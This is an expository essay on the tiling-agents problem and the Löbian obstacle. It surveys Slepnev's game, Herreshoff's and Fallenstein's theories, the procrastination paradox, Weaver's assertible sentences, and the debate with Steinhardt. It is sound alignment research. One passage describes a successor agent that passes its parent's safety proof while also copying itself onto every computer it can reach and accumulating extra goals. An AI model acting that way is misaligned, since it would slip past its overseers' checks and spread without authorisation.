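This is arguably cheating because no generation ever judges a successor. The first instance of A assumes that every instance delegates to B and proves that this yields a full score, without checking whether a successor that reasons in PA + Con(PA) would choose well. In a ten-round game, the other nine instances repeat the search with no new information and get the same result. A designer could replace those nine searches with a stored copy of B without changing any answer. The informal problem was how an agent can have good reason to trust a successor that will make such choices itself, but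 here the successor has no real choice to make.

Slepnev's point about time partly applies here too, since the first instance relies on proofs it has never seen and could not have found in the time available. However, these are proofs in PA, and the Löbian obstacle does not prevent an agent from trusting a theory weaker than its own.

He also argues that someone who did not know how A worked internally would not object to it, because they would see a series of agents answer hard questions and appoint copies of themselves. But the Vingean principle is about how the parent reasons, which its behaviour may not reveal. In the register example, a parent that simulates its successor and one that reasons about it abstractly both build the same successor. Researchers reject the first parent because of how it reached its decision, so they can't dismiss A's reasoning as an implementation detail.

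A better version of this argument is that if A's reasoning is defective in a way that matters, A should lose points because of it in some other game. Someone who thinks that A cheats should be able to describe that game.

Slepnev also wonders whether people do the same thing, since they have intuitions like "solve decision theory in the abstract and delegate to that". People do settle on general rules and apply them without rearguing them each time, but they can reconsider a rule when it works badly, while A's later instances only repeat the original choice. A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argued that any decision theory we come up with may have flaws that other agents can exploit, and suggested that a very powerful system should put its computation into finding and fixing such flaws before putting it into any particular theory. A instead spends a tiny part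 of its allowance on choosing a policy and nearly all the rest on carrying it out.

A's generality counts in its favour, since its code doesn't mention rounds, questions or successors. Slepnev wrote a general procedure for finding a high-scoring program, and in this game it leads to one that appoints copies. An agent designed only to maximise its score has no reason to do anything more elaborate, so A can be a reasonable decision procedure and still be a degenerate solution to the tiling problem. The fault is in the game, where a strategy can get full marks without judging successors.

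### A rule against meta-quining

Slepnev could not say which new principle would exclude A. He tentatively suggested "some kind of" no meta-quining principle, but gave no definition. Presumably he called it "meta" because A has no instruction to copy itself. It searches for a good program, and the program it finds does the copying.

This is hard to turn into a workable requirement. Forbidding B to contain A's source code would not be enough, because the game gives the agent the source code of U, which includes A, and B could copy the text from there. B could also appoint a program that differs trivially from A.

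Another option is to require the choice of successor to depend on the question. B could comply by adding the text of each question to A's source code as a comment, which has no effect when the program runs.

A ban on choosing a policy before seeing the input would exclude A, but also every other updateless agent. Some researchers regard updateless agents as good candidates for tiling. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility and studies several versions of UDT. It would be hard to justify disqualifying all updateless agents because of one odd example.

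A reply to Slepnev's post suggests changing the game instead. Researchers would first think informally about what they want from self-modification, then refine that into a toy problem that A can't solve. The new condition would then have a justification beyond excluding A.

### Judging a successor that someone else offers

The chocolate problem from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* does require an agent to judge successors, because program X must accept or reject any program Y it is offered. A program wins if it and all its successors say yes to chocolate. Slepnev wanted a winning program that accepts more than exact copies of itself. He assumed that X can find out whether PA proves any given statement.

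His first attempt accepts Y if PA proves the implication "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This looks sensible, but Löb's theorem makes X accept every program:

1. If Y is a winner, the implication is true.
2. If Y is a loser and X accepts it, X is a loser too. The "if" part of the implication is then false, so the implication is true.
3. X accepts Y whenever PA proves the implication. PA can therefore prove that if the implication is provable, it is true.
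4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the implication, so X accepts Y.

His second attempt counts the steps to a loss. A program loses in one step if it rejects chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that rejects chocolate, and so on. X accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X.

This program is a winner if PA is sound. X can't lose in one step, so no program it accepts can lose in one step. X therefore can't lose in two steps, so no program it accepts can lose in two steps, and so on for any number of steps. X accepts itself, some modified versions of itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner. It doesn't need a proof that it is a winner, because it only compares Y with X.

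X has a criterion it can apply to an unfamiliar program, and A has nothing similar. If Slepnev had turned the chocolate problem into a game for A, A's search might have settled on accepting only copies of A, since that policy is enough to win. To exclude that policy, the game would have to reward an agent for accepting good successors that are not copies.

### The replies to the post

One commenter on Slepnev's post saw a usable general principle in the way A divides the work between a strong theory and PA. The commenter also thought this principle might let an agent improve its own source code and still trust its future self. The agent would have to be able to predict and simulate every use its future self makes of the axioms for PA's soundness.

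The commenter recognized that this could seriously limit recursive self-improvement, in which each improved agent improves itself further. A successor needs the soundness axioms to choose its own successor, but it can use them only in ways its parent could predict. It could become much better at finding proofs in PA, but not at choosing successors in ways its parent had not foreseen. The choice of a successor is also the decision that the Vingean condition leaves out.

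The commenter worries about the growing number of simulations. For example, if each of ten agents has to simulate the strong reasoning of the other nine, and each simulation contains nine more, there are 81 simulations per agent at the second level. A does not have this difficulty, because its instances all perform the same search, which ignores the input.

The commenter who wrote about removing inefficiencies concluded that the next version of the tiling problem should involve nontrivial self-improvement as well as self-reproduction, but had no idea how to formalize this. Nobody else in the discussion proposed a way.

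Slepnev returned to the work two years later in a comment on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, writing that his most productive approach had been to invent crisp toy problems and try to solve them. His examples were his tiling formulation and Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. He did not mention A. The game has arguably been the more useful half of the post, since it gives other researchers something specific to fix.

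### Three variants of the game

Each of the following variants changes one feature of the game to see whether A can still earn the full score. Neither Slepnev nor the commenters worked through them.

**The agent does not know its environment in advance.** A fails as written because it searches for proofs about U, which requires U's source code. Without the code, it finds no proofs and has no basis for choosing a program. This failure is not a sign of cheating, because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave their agents a complete description of the world.

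Suppose A knows that U belongs to a family of games that differ only in their questions. A single proof can cover the whole family by treating the questions as variables, and A picks B as before.

The difficulty comes when different games require different policies and the agent learns which game it is in only after play begins. If there are few possible games, A can work out a policy for each one in advance. Otherwise, A could delegate to a program that waits, identifies the game and then searches for the best policy. *Conceptual Problems* makes the general point that deciding earlier is always better if one of the options is to decide later.

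But the later search would have to use PA + Con(PA), since the short proof that B succeeds depends on Con(PA). To delegate to the program that waits, A would have to trust conclusions the program reaches in A's own theory. Löb's theorem blocks this, so the original obstacle returns. A could overcome it with a stronger theory, but if agents kept learning important facts and choosing new policies, they would need another layer of axioms for each choice.

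*Conceptual Problems* notes that choosing a whole policy is also harder than choosing one action. An agent that does not recognize how poor its early beliefs are will commit to a policy too soon.

**The successor must use a better algorithm.** In the third round of the earlier example, the agent had 10¹⁵ steps and needed 10¹³ to find a proof. Suppose the designer cuts the allowance to 10¹² steps. B now runs out of steps, but a better search that needs only 10¹⁰ would succeed.

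If A can find the better search and prove that it works within K steps, A will use that search from the first round, and no successor will improve on its parent. The designer could prevent this by making the better search too hard to find before play begins. A can then choose a version of B that spends part of each round looking for improvements. This version adopts a new search only if PA proves that the new search finds a proof at least as quickly as the old one on every question. It then appoints an agent that uses the new search.

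A can approve this policy with no axiom beyond Con(PA). Every search still returns only answers that have a proof in PA, so the answers are correct for the same reason as before. If PA is consistent, the claims it proves about speed are also true. If one were false, the old search would be faster on some particular question. PA could prove this by a step-by-step computation of both searches, which would contradict its proof of the claim.

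A also has to prove what score it will get, and it can't know in advance that its successors will find the improvements in time. For A to survive, the designer would need to extend the scoring rule so that agents still get the point when no improvement is within reach.

In this variant, however, A is harder to accuse of cheating. Each agent now evaluates the successor it builds, using a comparison much like the one in the chocolate problem. But the test itself, which A chooses in the first round, never improves. If "nontrivial self-improvement" means only a faster search for proofs, a version of A can achieve it. A stricter requirement would be that agents also improve how they judge their successors.

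Suppose that some later questions have short proofs only in PA + Con(PA), and that U checks for proofs in that theory instead of PA.

B must now search PA + Con(PA). To prove that B's answers are right, A needs the consistency of PA + Con(PA), which that theory can't prove, so A fails as written. If the designer gives A another axiom stating that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, the original argument works again with the stronger theories in place of the old ones.

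In general, if B needs a theory T to answer the questions, A needs T + Con(T). A still needs a stronger theory than the program it delegates to, so it does not avoid the Löbian obstacle entirely. In a chain where each parent must prove its successor's theory sound, each additional generation requires another layer of axioms. But A needs only one extra layer, however many rounds the game has, because every instance starts again from the same theory and repeats the same short search.

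The drawback is that A can never use its full theory to answer a question. If the only short proof of an answer depends on Con(T), B won't find it, even though A accepts that axiom. The designer also has to choose T before the game begins. If later questions require a stronger theory, neither A nor its copies can adopt one.

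## Earlier technical solutions and why their authors called them partial

Before Slepnev, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had also got past the Löbian obstacle in ways that nobody would want a real agent to copy. Their 2013 paper contains two constructions in which agents go on approving successors forever. The paper calls these technical solutions, meaning that each shows a requirement can be satisfied but is not a plausible design for a rational agent. A fundamental solution would also be a sensible way for an agent to reason.

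### Four further requirements

Besides the three principles, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff listed four more specific requirements. The first, indefinitely tiling trust, is that the chain of successors can continue forever and that no agent in it reasons in a theory weaker than some fixed one, such as PA.

Reflectively coherent quantified belief requires that if an agent proves it can prove φ(n) for each number n, it also proves that φ(n) holds for every n. Peano arithmetic fails this requirement in the hydra game, because it proves that it has a proof for each tree height but does not prove the result for all heights.

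In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver restated the other two, reflective and naturalistic trust, for a machine that may act once it has proved a certain sentence. Reflective trust would let the machine act when it can easily prove that a proof exists but could never write it out, perhaps because it is astronomically long. Naturalistic trust extends this to other reasoners. Suppose the machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the machine's own theory and reports them. From each report, the machine learns only that a sentence is provable. Without naturalistic trust, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it knows in advance that the proof will pass.

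Weaver also proved that no theory can fully satisfy the requirement about quantified belief. Let S be any consistent theory that includes PA and whose axioms a program can list, and let A(g) be the statement that the number g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S.

1. S can prove that, for every g, it proves A(g). If g encodes no such proof, a finite computation confirms this, so S proves A(g). If g does encode one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g).
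2. If S met the requirement, it would therefore prove that A(g) holds for every g.
3. That is the consistency of S, which S cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said that one of their constructions met this requirement. Weaver argues that it can do so only in a weaker sense, for proofs in some theory other than its own.

### Theories that each trust the next

No theory can prove itself sound, so the first construction, due to Herreshoff, uses an infinite sequence of theories, each intended to prove the next one sound. Each theory consists of PA and axioms of the form "if the next theory proves φ, then φ".

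Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof, mainly by Will Sawin, that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, even though it looks circular because each theory refers to the next and there is no last one to start from. But these particular theories are inconsistent. Raising every index by one turns a proof in theory 0 into a proof in theory 1, and theory 0 can prove this. Theory 0 therefore proves that if it proves 0 = 1, so does theory 1. Since it also proves theory 1 sound, it proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

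Herreshoff's repair was to attach a condition to each axiom. The theory T-n has the axioms of PA and, for every φ, the axiom

ψ(n) → (if T-(n+1) proves φ, then φ).

Here ψ(n) means "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF". ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which is far stronger than PA and can express nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

For any particular number n, PA can settle ψ(n) by decoding the number and checking the result. The agent that reasons in T-1000 confirms that 1,000 does not encode a contradiction in ZF, and can then rely on the soundness of T-1001. This lets it infer "b leads to the goal" from "T-1001 proves that action b leads to the goal", a step that Löb's theorem normally blocks. Its successor confirms the same thing about 1,001 and trusts T-1002. The chain never ends, and every agent in it reasons in a theory at least as strong as PA.

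Raising the indices no longer causes a contradiction. That argument would need ψ(n) for all n at once, which amounts to the consistency of ZF, and PA cannot prove that. The full argument that T-0 is consistent goes as follows:

1. Suppose T-0 proves a contradiction. Some axiom in the proof must then be false. The axioms of PA are true, so the culprit is one of the added axioms. For that axiom to be false, ψ(0) must hold and T-1 must prove some false φ.
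2. The proof of φ in T-1 must also use a false axiom, which means that ψ(1) holds and T-2 proves something false. This continues forever.
3. So if T-0 is inconsistent, ψ(n) holds for every n, and ZF is consistent.
4. Steps 1 to 3 need only PA and a definition of truth for arithmetic. A theory with those resources, if T-0 really were inconsistent, could check the contradiction and conclude that ZF is consistent.
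5. ZF proves every arithmetical statement that this theory proves. ZF would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

T-0 is therefore consistent if ZF is, but it is not sound. It proves that ψ(n) is false for some n, so an agent that reasons in T-0 believes that ZF is inconsistent. For any specific number, the agent can prove that the number does not encode the contradiction, but it still believes that some number does. At that number the condition fails and the added axioms have no effect. So the agent also believes that its line of trusted successors is finite, although it is infinite.

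### The procrastination paradox

A theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong shows that replacing ψ with a cleverer condition cannot avoid the false belief. Yudkowsky reports the theorem in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013. If each theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms of arithmetic but also contains "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every theory in the sequence is therefore wrong about the ordinary numbers.

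The theorem's name comes from a story about a button. In the version in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), an agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same source code. The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so waiting is fine. It waits, reasons the same way at every later step, and never presses the button.

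The proof version of the story has one agent for each theory. Agent i presses the button unless Tᵢ proves that some later agent will. The argument assumes that a program can list the theories, so that each theory can refer to the next one's proofs.

1. Tᵢ considers two cases for agent i + 1. If that agent presses the button, then some agent after i presses it.
2. If that agent does not press it, then Tᵢ₊₁ proves that some agent after i + 1 will. Tᵢ proves that Tᵢ₊₁ is sound, so some later agent does press it.
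3. In both cases some agent after i presses the button, so Tᵢ proves that this will happen.
4. The same holds for every i. Each agent therefore leaves the button to a later one, no agent ever presses it, and every theory in the sequence has proved something false.

The same reasoning shows why Herreshoff's theories prove that ZF is inconsistent. PA proves that if ψ(i) holds, agent i does not press the button. T-0 proves that some later agent does press it. So T-0 proves that ψ(i) fails for some i, and therefore that ZF contains a contradiction. According to Yudkowsky's note, this general result replaced an earlier argument about T-n, one step of which had come into doubt.

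The paradox also shows that the Löbian obstacle has a benefit. An agent that reasons in ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) cannot prove that its later self's arguments are sound, so it cannot justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. None of the four requirements guards against this, because they all call for more trust, and an agent that never presses its button already has too much.

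One objection is that the paradox depends on an endless future. If someone must press the button by step 100, the agent at step 100 cannot wait, and the earlier agents can safely leave the job to it. The objection has some force, because T-0 is consistent and a finite computation could check any claim about events before a fixed deadline, as in Slepnev's game. Whatever T-0 proves about such events is therefore true. Its proofs that something will never happen also have true conclusions. The false statements it proves are claims that something will happen eventually, with no limit on when.

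### Trust limited to one kind of statement

That suggests letting each agent trust only the kinds of proof that cannot mislead it. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, another note from the December 2013 workshop, describes a sequence she constructed with Paul Christiano. All of its theories are sound, but each proves only that the next is consistent.

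Consistency is enough for statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check each case. If the next theory proved a false statement of this form, it could also prove a counterexample and would be inconsistent. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, ψ(ℓ) says that the AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ. "The button gets pressed at some time" has a different form, so consistency does not justify the reasoning behind the paradox.

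Goals that involve expected reward can also be put into the right form. Fallenstein and Soares's agent has a fallback action, which might be to do nothing, and a component called the suggester that looks for something better. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the suggestion's expected reward is at least as high as the fallback's. Rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less.

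Suppose the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so that the steps after the third have a total weight of ⅛. If the suggested plan earns 0.6 over the first three steps, it can earn at most 0.725 in total. If the fallback has earned 0.8 by then, a finite calculation shows that the suggestion is worse. Claiming that the suggestion is at least as good means claiming that no such calculation will refute it. That claim has the form "for every ℓ", so an agent can trust its successor's proof of it.

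Fallenstein and Soares had trouble extending their methods to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that doing so is better than continuing unchanged. Such a machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory could justify any policy, including the best one. The machine therefore cannot rule out that continuing unchanged would lead to the best policy, so it cannot prove that any other action is strictly better.

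Logicians have found a limit to Fallenstein's repair. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from the result that no program can list a sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. Being 2-consistent is stronger than being consistent but weaker than being sound. So a chain of sound theories can pass on trust in some kinds of statement, but not in all.

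### Safety for an unknown number of steps

The other construction in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, due to Fallenstein, lets every generation use the same theory. It goes by the name of parametric polymorphism. The theory, Tκ, adds to PA a new constant κ, which stands for some natural number without any indication of which. Its extra axioms state, for every φ:

If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

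If Tκ could prove that κ is positive, it would prove its own consistency and be inconsistent. But it cannot prove this, because κ might be 0, in which case the condition in the extra axioms fails and the axioms are trivially true.

The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. Suppose they are true when κ is 5. Then everything Tκ proves is also true when κ is 5. When κ is 6, the extra axioms require that whatever Tκ proves is true with 5 in place of κ, which we have just shown. The same argument leads from any number to the next, starting from 0.

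An agent that uses Tκ takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe for κ steps. It can approve a copy of itself:

1. The copy acts only after finding a proof in Tκ that its action is safe for κ steps.
2. If κ > 0, the parent can infer that the copy's action is safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. Building the copy takes one step, and the parent can check directly that nothing goes wrong during it. With the other κ − 1 steps, this makes κ steps of safety.
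4. If κ = 0, there are no steps to check.

Either way, building the copy meets the parent's own standard, and the copy can approve another in the same way. The designer can draw the stronger conclusion that the action is safe for any number of steps, because the parent's theorem is true for every value of κ.

The parent cannot draw that conclusion, because it knows κ only as a single unknown number. It does resist procrastination. If its goal is to have the button pressed within κ steps from now, waiting fails when κ is 0, so the parent cannot prove that waiting is acceptable.

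The defect of Tκ is harder to state than that of T-n because Tκ proves nothing false. Nobody can say what an agent that believed Tκ would have in mind. It would regard its own proofs as reliable if κ is positive, but have no way to find out whether it is, and it would care about safety for exactly κ steps. Nothing in the world corresponds to κ, which exists to make the proof work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not offer Tκ as a realistic picture of how an agent might think.

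### A separate criterion for self-modification

The split decision criterion uses no unusual theories, but it breaks the naturalistic principle. The agent reasons in PA and applies a lower standard to building successors than to taking ordinary actions. To build a successor, it only has to prove that the successor will act only on a PA proof of success. It can prove this by inspecting the successor's design, without the step that Löb's theorem blocks.

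This gives endless tiling with no loss of strength, but it does not help meet the other three requirements. The agent still cannot act on a theorem it merely knows to be provable, or on an assistant's report, unless the designer adds a special rule for each.

The lower standard also allows the agent to procrastinate. An agent whose goal is to get the button pressed can build a copy of itself instead, which meets the standard, and the copy can build another. If this continues, each approval is correct under the rule, but nobody presses the button. Doing nothing is harmless in the register example, but it defeats any goal that requires someone to act eventually.

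Another difficulty also affects T-n and Tκ. All of these criteria require the successor's actions to achieve the goal, but they do not forbid it to pursue other things at the same time. Suppose a successor in the register example writes 2 and 6 and also copies itself onto every computer it can reach. The proof that the registers will hold the right numbers is unaffected, so the parent can approve this successor. The successor's own successor might add another aim, and over many generations these additions would accumulate.

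A designer might have a valid proof that the hundredth successor still pursues the original goal and yet have no idea what else it pursues. Requiring each successor to be an exact copy would prevent extra goals, but it would also rule out improvements. An agent that tries to get the highest score, instead of accepting any action good enough to achieve a goal, would reject extra goals that lowered its score but would have no reason to reject those that left it unchanged.

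### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver looked for a principled way to let a machine act on sentences it has proved to be provable. The obvious rule is that if a sentence A permits an action, so does "A is provable". This secures reflective and naturalistic trust, but it does not help with quantified belief. It also fails when the machine proves only that "A is true or A is provable", a case Cameron Freer suggested to him. Either alternative would permit the action, but the machine has proved neither.

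Simply deleting every reference to provability would not work. PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. Removing both references to provability turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver's answer uses assertible sentences, meaning sentences that have a perfect rational justification. In his system, A implies "A is assertible". A statement about all numbers is assertible exactly when each of its instances is, and "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is or B is. He does not assume that if A is assertible then A is true. He also does not assume that for every sentence about assertibility, either the sentence or its negation holds. As a result, a sentence that denies its own assertibility does not lead to a contradiction.

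The system also has an axiom stating that its other axioms are assertible. Each rule of inference preserves assertibility, so the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the system cannot infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is assertible. Weaver then adds the box rule, under which "A is assertible" permits any action that A permits. A machine that proves "for each n, I can prove A(n)" can now infer that every A(n) is assertible, and therefore that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible, which is enough for it to act.

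This works only if the underlying arithmetic is sound. Weaver notes that if the designer adds to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the box rule would then permit every action. The machine's trust in its own reasoning therefore depends on soundness, which only the designer can know. The split criterion has the same dependence, but the box rule at least treats every action alike.

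Delegation to an agent that acts on its own is harder, because the first agent must vouch for every judgement the second might make. One of Weaver's suggestions is to forbid such delegation. The second agent would only prove theorems and report them, and a machine that modifies itself would not be allowed to change certain parts of its code.

Weaver doubts that any ordinary solution exists if the successor must be free to act. He calls the two infinite sequences in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable unless someone fundamentally changes the problem.

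His own alternative is similar. He introduces infinitely many constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each greater by one than the next. Agent i acts only on a proof of a statement in which "it is assertible that" is repeated κᵢ times before "the goal will be achieved". When agent 2 finds such a proof, agent 1 can infer that its conclusion is assertible. This adds one repetition, giving κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, the number agent 1 requires.

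All the agents use the same theory, but the standard they apply changes from one to the next. Ordinary numbers can't serve as the constants, because counting down from any number eventually ends. Adding layers of soundness axioms to PA failed for the same reason. Nonstandard constants let the countdown continue. The system can still be consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of the constants, and ordinary numbers can stand in for those. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified very large number. He assumes without proof that his earlier theorems carry over to this system.

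### Logics of knowledge and belief

Another way to avoid Löb's theorem is to remove one of the conditions it depends on. Dan Willard did this by weakening arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) instead changes the rules for what an agent knows and believes. Philosophers and game theorists often use logics in which Kφ means that an agent knows φ, and Kφ → φ holds because knowledge implies truth. If the agent can also consider sentences that refer to themselves, the most popular of these logics lead to Löb's theorem, which then implies that the agent knows everything.

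Ahrenbach removes positive introspection, the principle that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. He argues that this suits human-like agents, who are not always aware of what they know. He also removes the corresponding principle for belief. In its place, the stronger of his two logics requires that an agent who believes φ considers it possible that it knows φ. He calls a logic Löb-safe if it lacks at least one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem or does not require the agent to be consistent, and he shows that both of his logics are Löb-safe.

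Neither logic is safe from a simpler argument, however. Let φ be the sentence "the agent does not know φ".

1. Suppose the agent knows φ. Knowledge implies truth, so φ is true, and the agent does not know φ. This is a contradiction, so the agent does not know φ.
2. That is what φ states, so the logic proves φ.
3. Both logics include the rule that an agent knows whatever the logic proves. So the agent knows φ, which contradicts step 1.

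This is a version of the knower paradox, and it does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must allow self-referential sentences, but allowing them makes both of his logics inconsistent. They satisfy his definition of safety because it concerns the ingredients of Löb's theorem, whereas the informal problem was to keep a reflective agent's reasoning consistent.

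Even without this flaw, the logics would suit tiling agents poorly. An agent that has found a proof in PA can check it and prove that it exists, so its counterpart of positive introspection is a fact about arithmetic, and a designer cannot choose to drop it.

### Why publish a solution nobody accepts?

Before 2013, researchers did not know whether Löb's theorem ruled out endless trust between agents of a fixed minimum strength. T-n and Tκ show that it does not. No one would want an agent to believe either theory, but knowing that the requirement can be met gives researchers a reason to keep looking for a better way to meet it.

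Stating a construction's defect clearly also gives other people something to repair. Within months of T-n, Fallenstein and Christiano found a sound sequence that removed its false beliefs but worked for a narrower range of goals. Fallenstein and Soares similarly found the chain of ever weaker theories unsatisfactory but thought it might lead to better ideas.

Some of the defects are easier to turn into new requirements than others. Requiring every agent's theory to be sound excludes T-n, and the naturalistic principle already excludes the split criterion. Tκ satisfies both, but it is open to the objection that κ means nothing to the agent. No one, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, has expressed this objection as a formal condition.

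| Construction | Indefinitely tiling trust | Reflectively coherent quantified belief | Reflective and naturalistic trust | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's T-n | Yes, never below PA | For proofs in later theories, not its own | For proofs in later theories, not its own | Proves that ZF is inconsistent |
| Fallenstein and Christiano's sound sequence | Yes, for goals of the form "for every ℓ" | For statements of that form, in later theories | For statements of that form, in later theories | Does not cover goals that require something to happen eventually |
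| Fallenstein's Tκ | Yes, with one theory throughout | Only if κ > 0, which the agent cannot prove | Only if κ > 0, which the agent cannot prove | No sensible state of mind corresponds to believing it |
| Split criterion | Yes, by a special rule | No | No | Approves successors without proof that they will succeed |
| Weaver's box rule | Only for assistants that do not act | Yes, as permission to act | Yes, as permission to act | Depends on the designer choosing a sound theory |
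| Weaver's κᵢ | Yes, with one theory and changing standards | Only with further changes | Only with further changes | No ordinary numbers fit the constants |

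## Probabilistic tiling, and the charge that the obstacle comes from the formalism

Slepnev's game was too easy to satisfy, but a formalisation can also be too hard if it contains a difficulty that the informal problem lacks. Several critics have said this about the Löbian obstacle. People trust their own future judgement, and programmers verify software, without running into Löb's theorem. If the obstacle exists only because researchers chose to model agents as proof searchers, then constructions such as T-n and parametric polymorphism solve a problem that no real agent faces.

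In the abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff trace the difficulty to building a formalism "in the most straightforward way", so a less straightforward one might avoid it. Researchers say in a document that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy posted online that they work with logical sentences mainly because a large body of theory for handling them already exists. They also consider this the simplest setting for toy models of limited reasoners. Those are good reasons to start with logic, but a difficulty found in the simplest setting may disappear in another.

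### Steinhardt's objection

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, argued in *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* that theoretical progress often comes much later than it could have. Some of his examples came from MIRI's own work. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student with experience in program verification, replied that MIRI's interest in Löb's theorem came from a failure to think concretely. He said that humans predict their own behaviour fairly well, and that he had seen no argument that AI systems should be different. He added that program analysts routinely prove facts about programs, although no algorithm can settle such questions for every program.

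Christiano, whose work on probabilistic logic was one of Muehlhauser's examples, agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated its significance. But he pointed out that nobody had a formal framework for reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". Humans seem to reason this way, which suggests that such a framework exists but doesn't show what it is.

Fallenstein also replied, having already answered similar objections in Muehlhauser's (2013) interview with her about MIRI's workshops, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. She thought the comparison with program analysis missed the point. That comparison rests on Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding whether a program's behaviour has a given property, though analysts can still handle many useful classes of programs. The Löbian obstacle is unrelated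 to the programs they cannot handle, because it arises even when an agent makes a trivial change to itself and tries to argue that the new version is safe because it will do only what it has proved safe.

Steinhardt then sketched a self-modifying program that may replace the function that chooses its actions only after verifying that, from some point on, the new function always yields more utility. To make verification feasible, the program divides the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and records which groups might lead to which, including any transition it is unsure about. An algorithm can answer any question about such a finite system. The program can also limit itself to replacements that are easy to verify. More generally, Steinhardt suggested that it could require a proof of safety with every proposed change.

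Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work had started from this rule. A designer who considers the rule safe assumes that a change proved safe really is safe, and a program can't make that inference about proofs in its own theory. Detailed checks might replace the inference for the next version or two. But a much smarter predecessor will build the millionth version, using design principles that the first version does not understand. The first version can only argue in general terms that each generation builds safe successors because its parent built it to do so.

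Another commenter proposed a concrete test in which an AI system controls a robot arm in a box containing cake ingredients and a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The system may rewrite its own code if the module approves, and it proposes to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one. The commenter asked whether the module would refuse.

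PA can prove that both routines sort every list in the same way, so the module can show that the new program chooses as safely as the old one (leaving aside any effects of its speed). To show that the new program is safe in absolute terms, the module would also have to show that its own future vetoes will be reliable, and that difficulty would arise even if the code did not change. A comparison with the present agent is therefore enough for many modest improvements, as in Slepnev's chocolate problem. This favours Steinhardt's position, although the comparison helps less with a successor that reasons in an entirely new way.

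The two eventually traced their disagreement to how much confidence self-modification requires. Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent by making billions of small changes to itself. She did not think ordinary human reasoning could justify enough confidence in each change, and formal proof was the only method she knew that could. Steinhardt confirmed, with some hedging, that he expected some form of reasoning closer to human reasoning to be safe enough and to avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem. Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely.

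Steinhardt also wanted a concrete example of a system that would run into the obstacle. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, because nobody knew how to write down any real self-improving AI system. Löb's theorem applies to agents that demand proof, but neither of them could show whether a real agent would have to demand it, so the charge remained open.

### Changing the theory, or its interpretation

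In *On the Löbian obstacle*, Bak objects that MIRI's papers give no reason for considering only theories as strong as PA, although Gödel's second theorem does not apply to some weaker theories. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff mention Willard's weak arithmetics only briefly, and some later summaries of the problem omit the restriction to strong theories. Bak proposes strongly normalising systems, which are logics that also serve as programming languages in which every program halts. Such systems are consistent, and Bak hopes to find some that can prove their own consistency and are still practical for everyday programming. All agents could then share one system and trust each other's proofs.

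The complaint is fair, but the proposal is only a plan for research. A system in which every program halts can still be subject to Gödel's second theorem, if it can express and prove enough arithmetic. Willard's theories avoid the theorem, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. A designer who adopts a weaker theory also gives up some useful theorems. Losing them once is better than losing more in every generation, as happens in the descending chain, but the loss may still be too large for an agent that has to reason about computers and programs.

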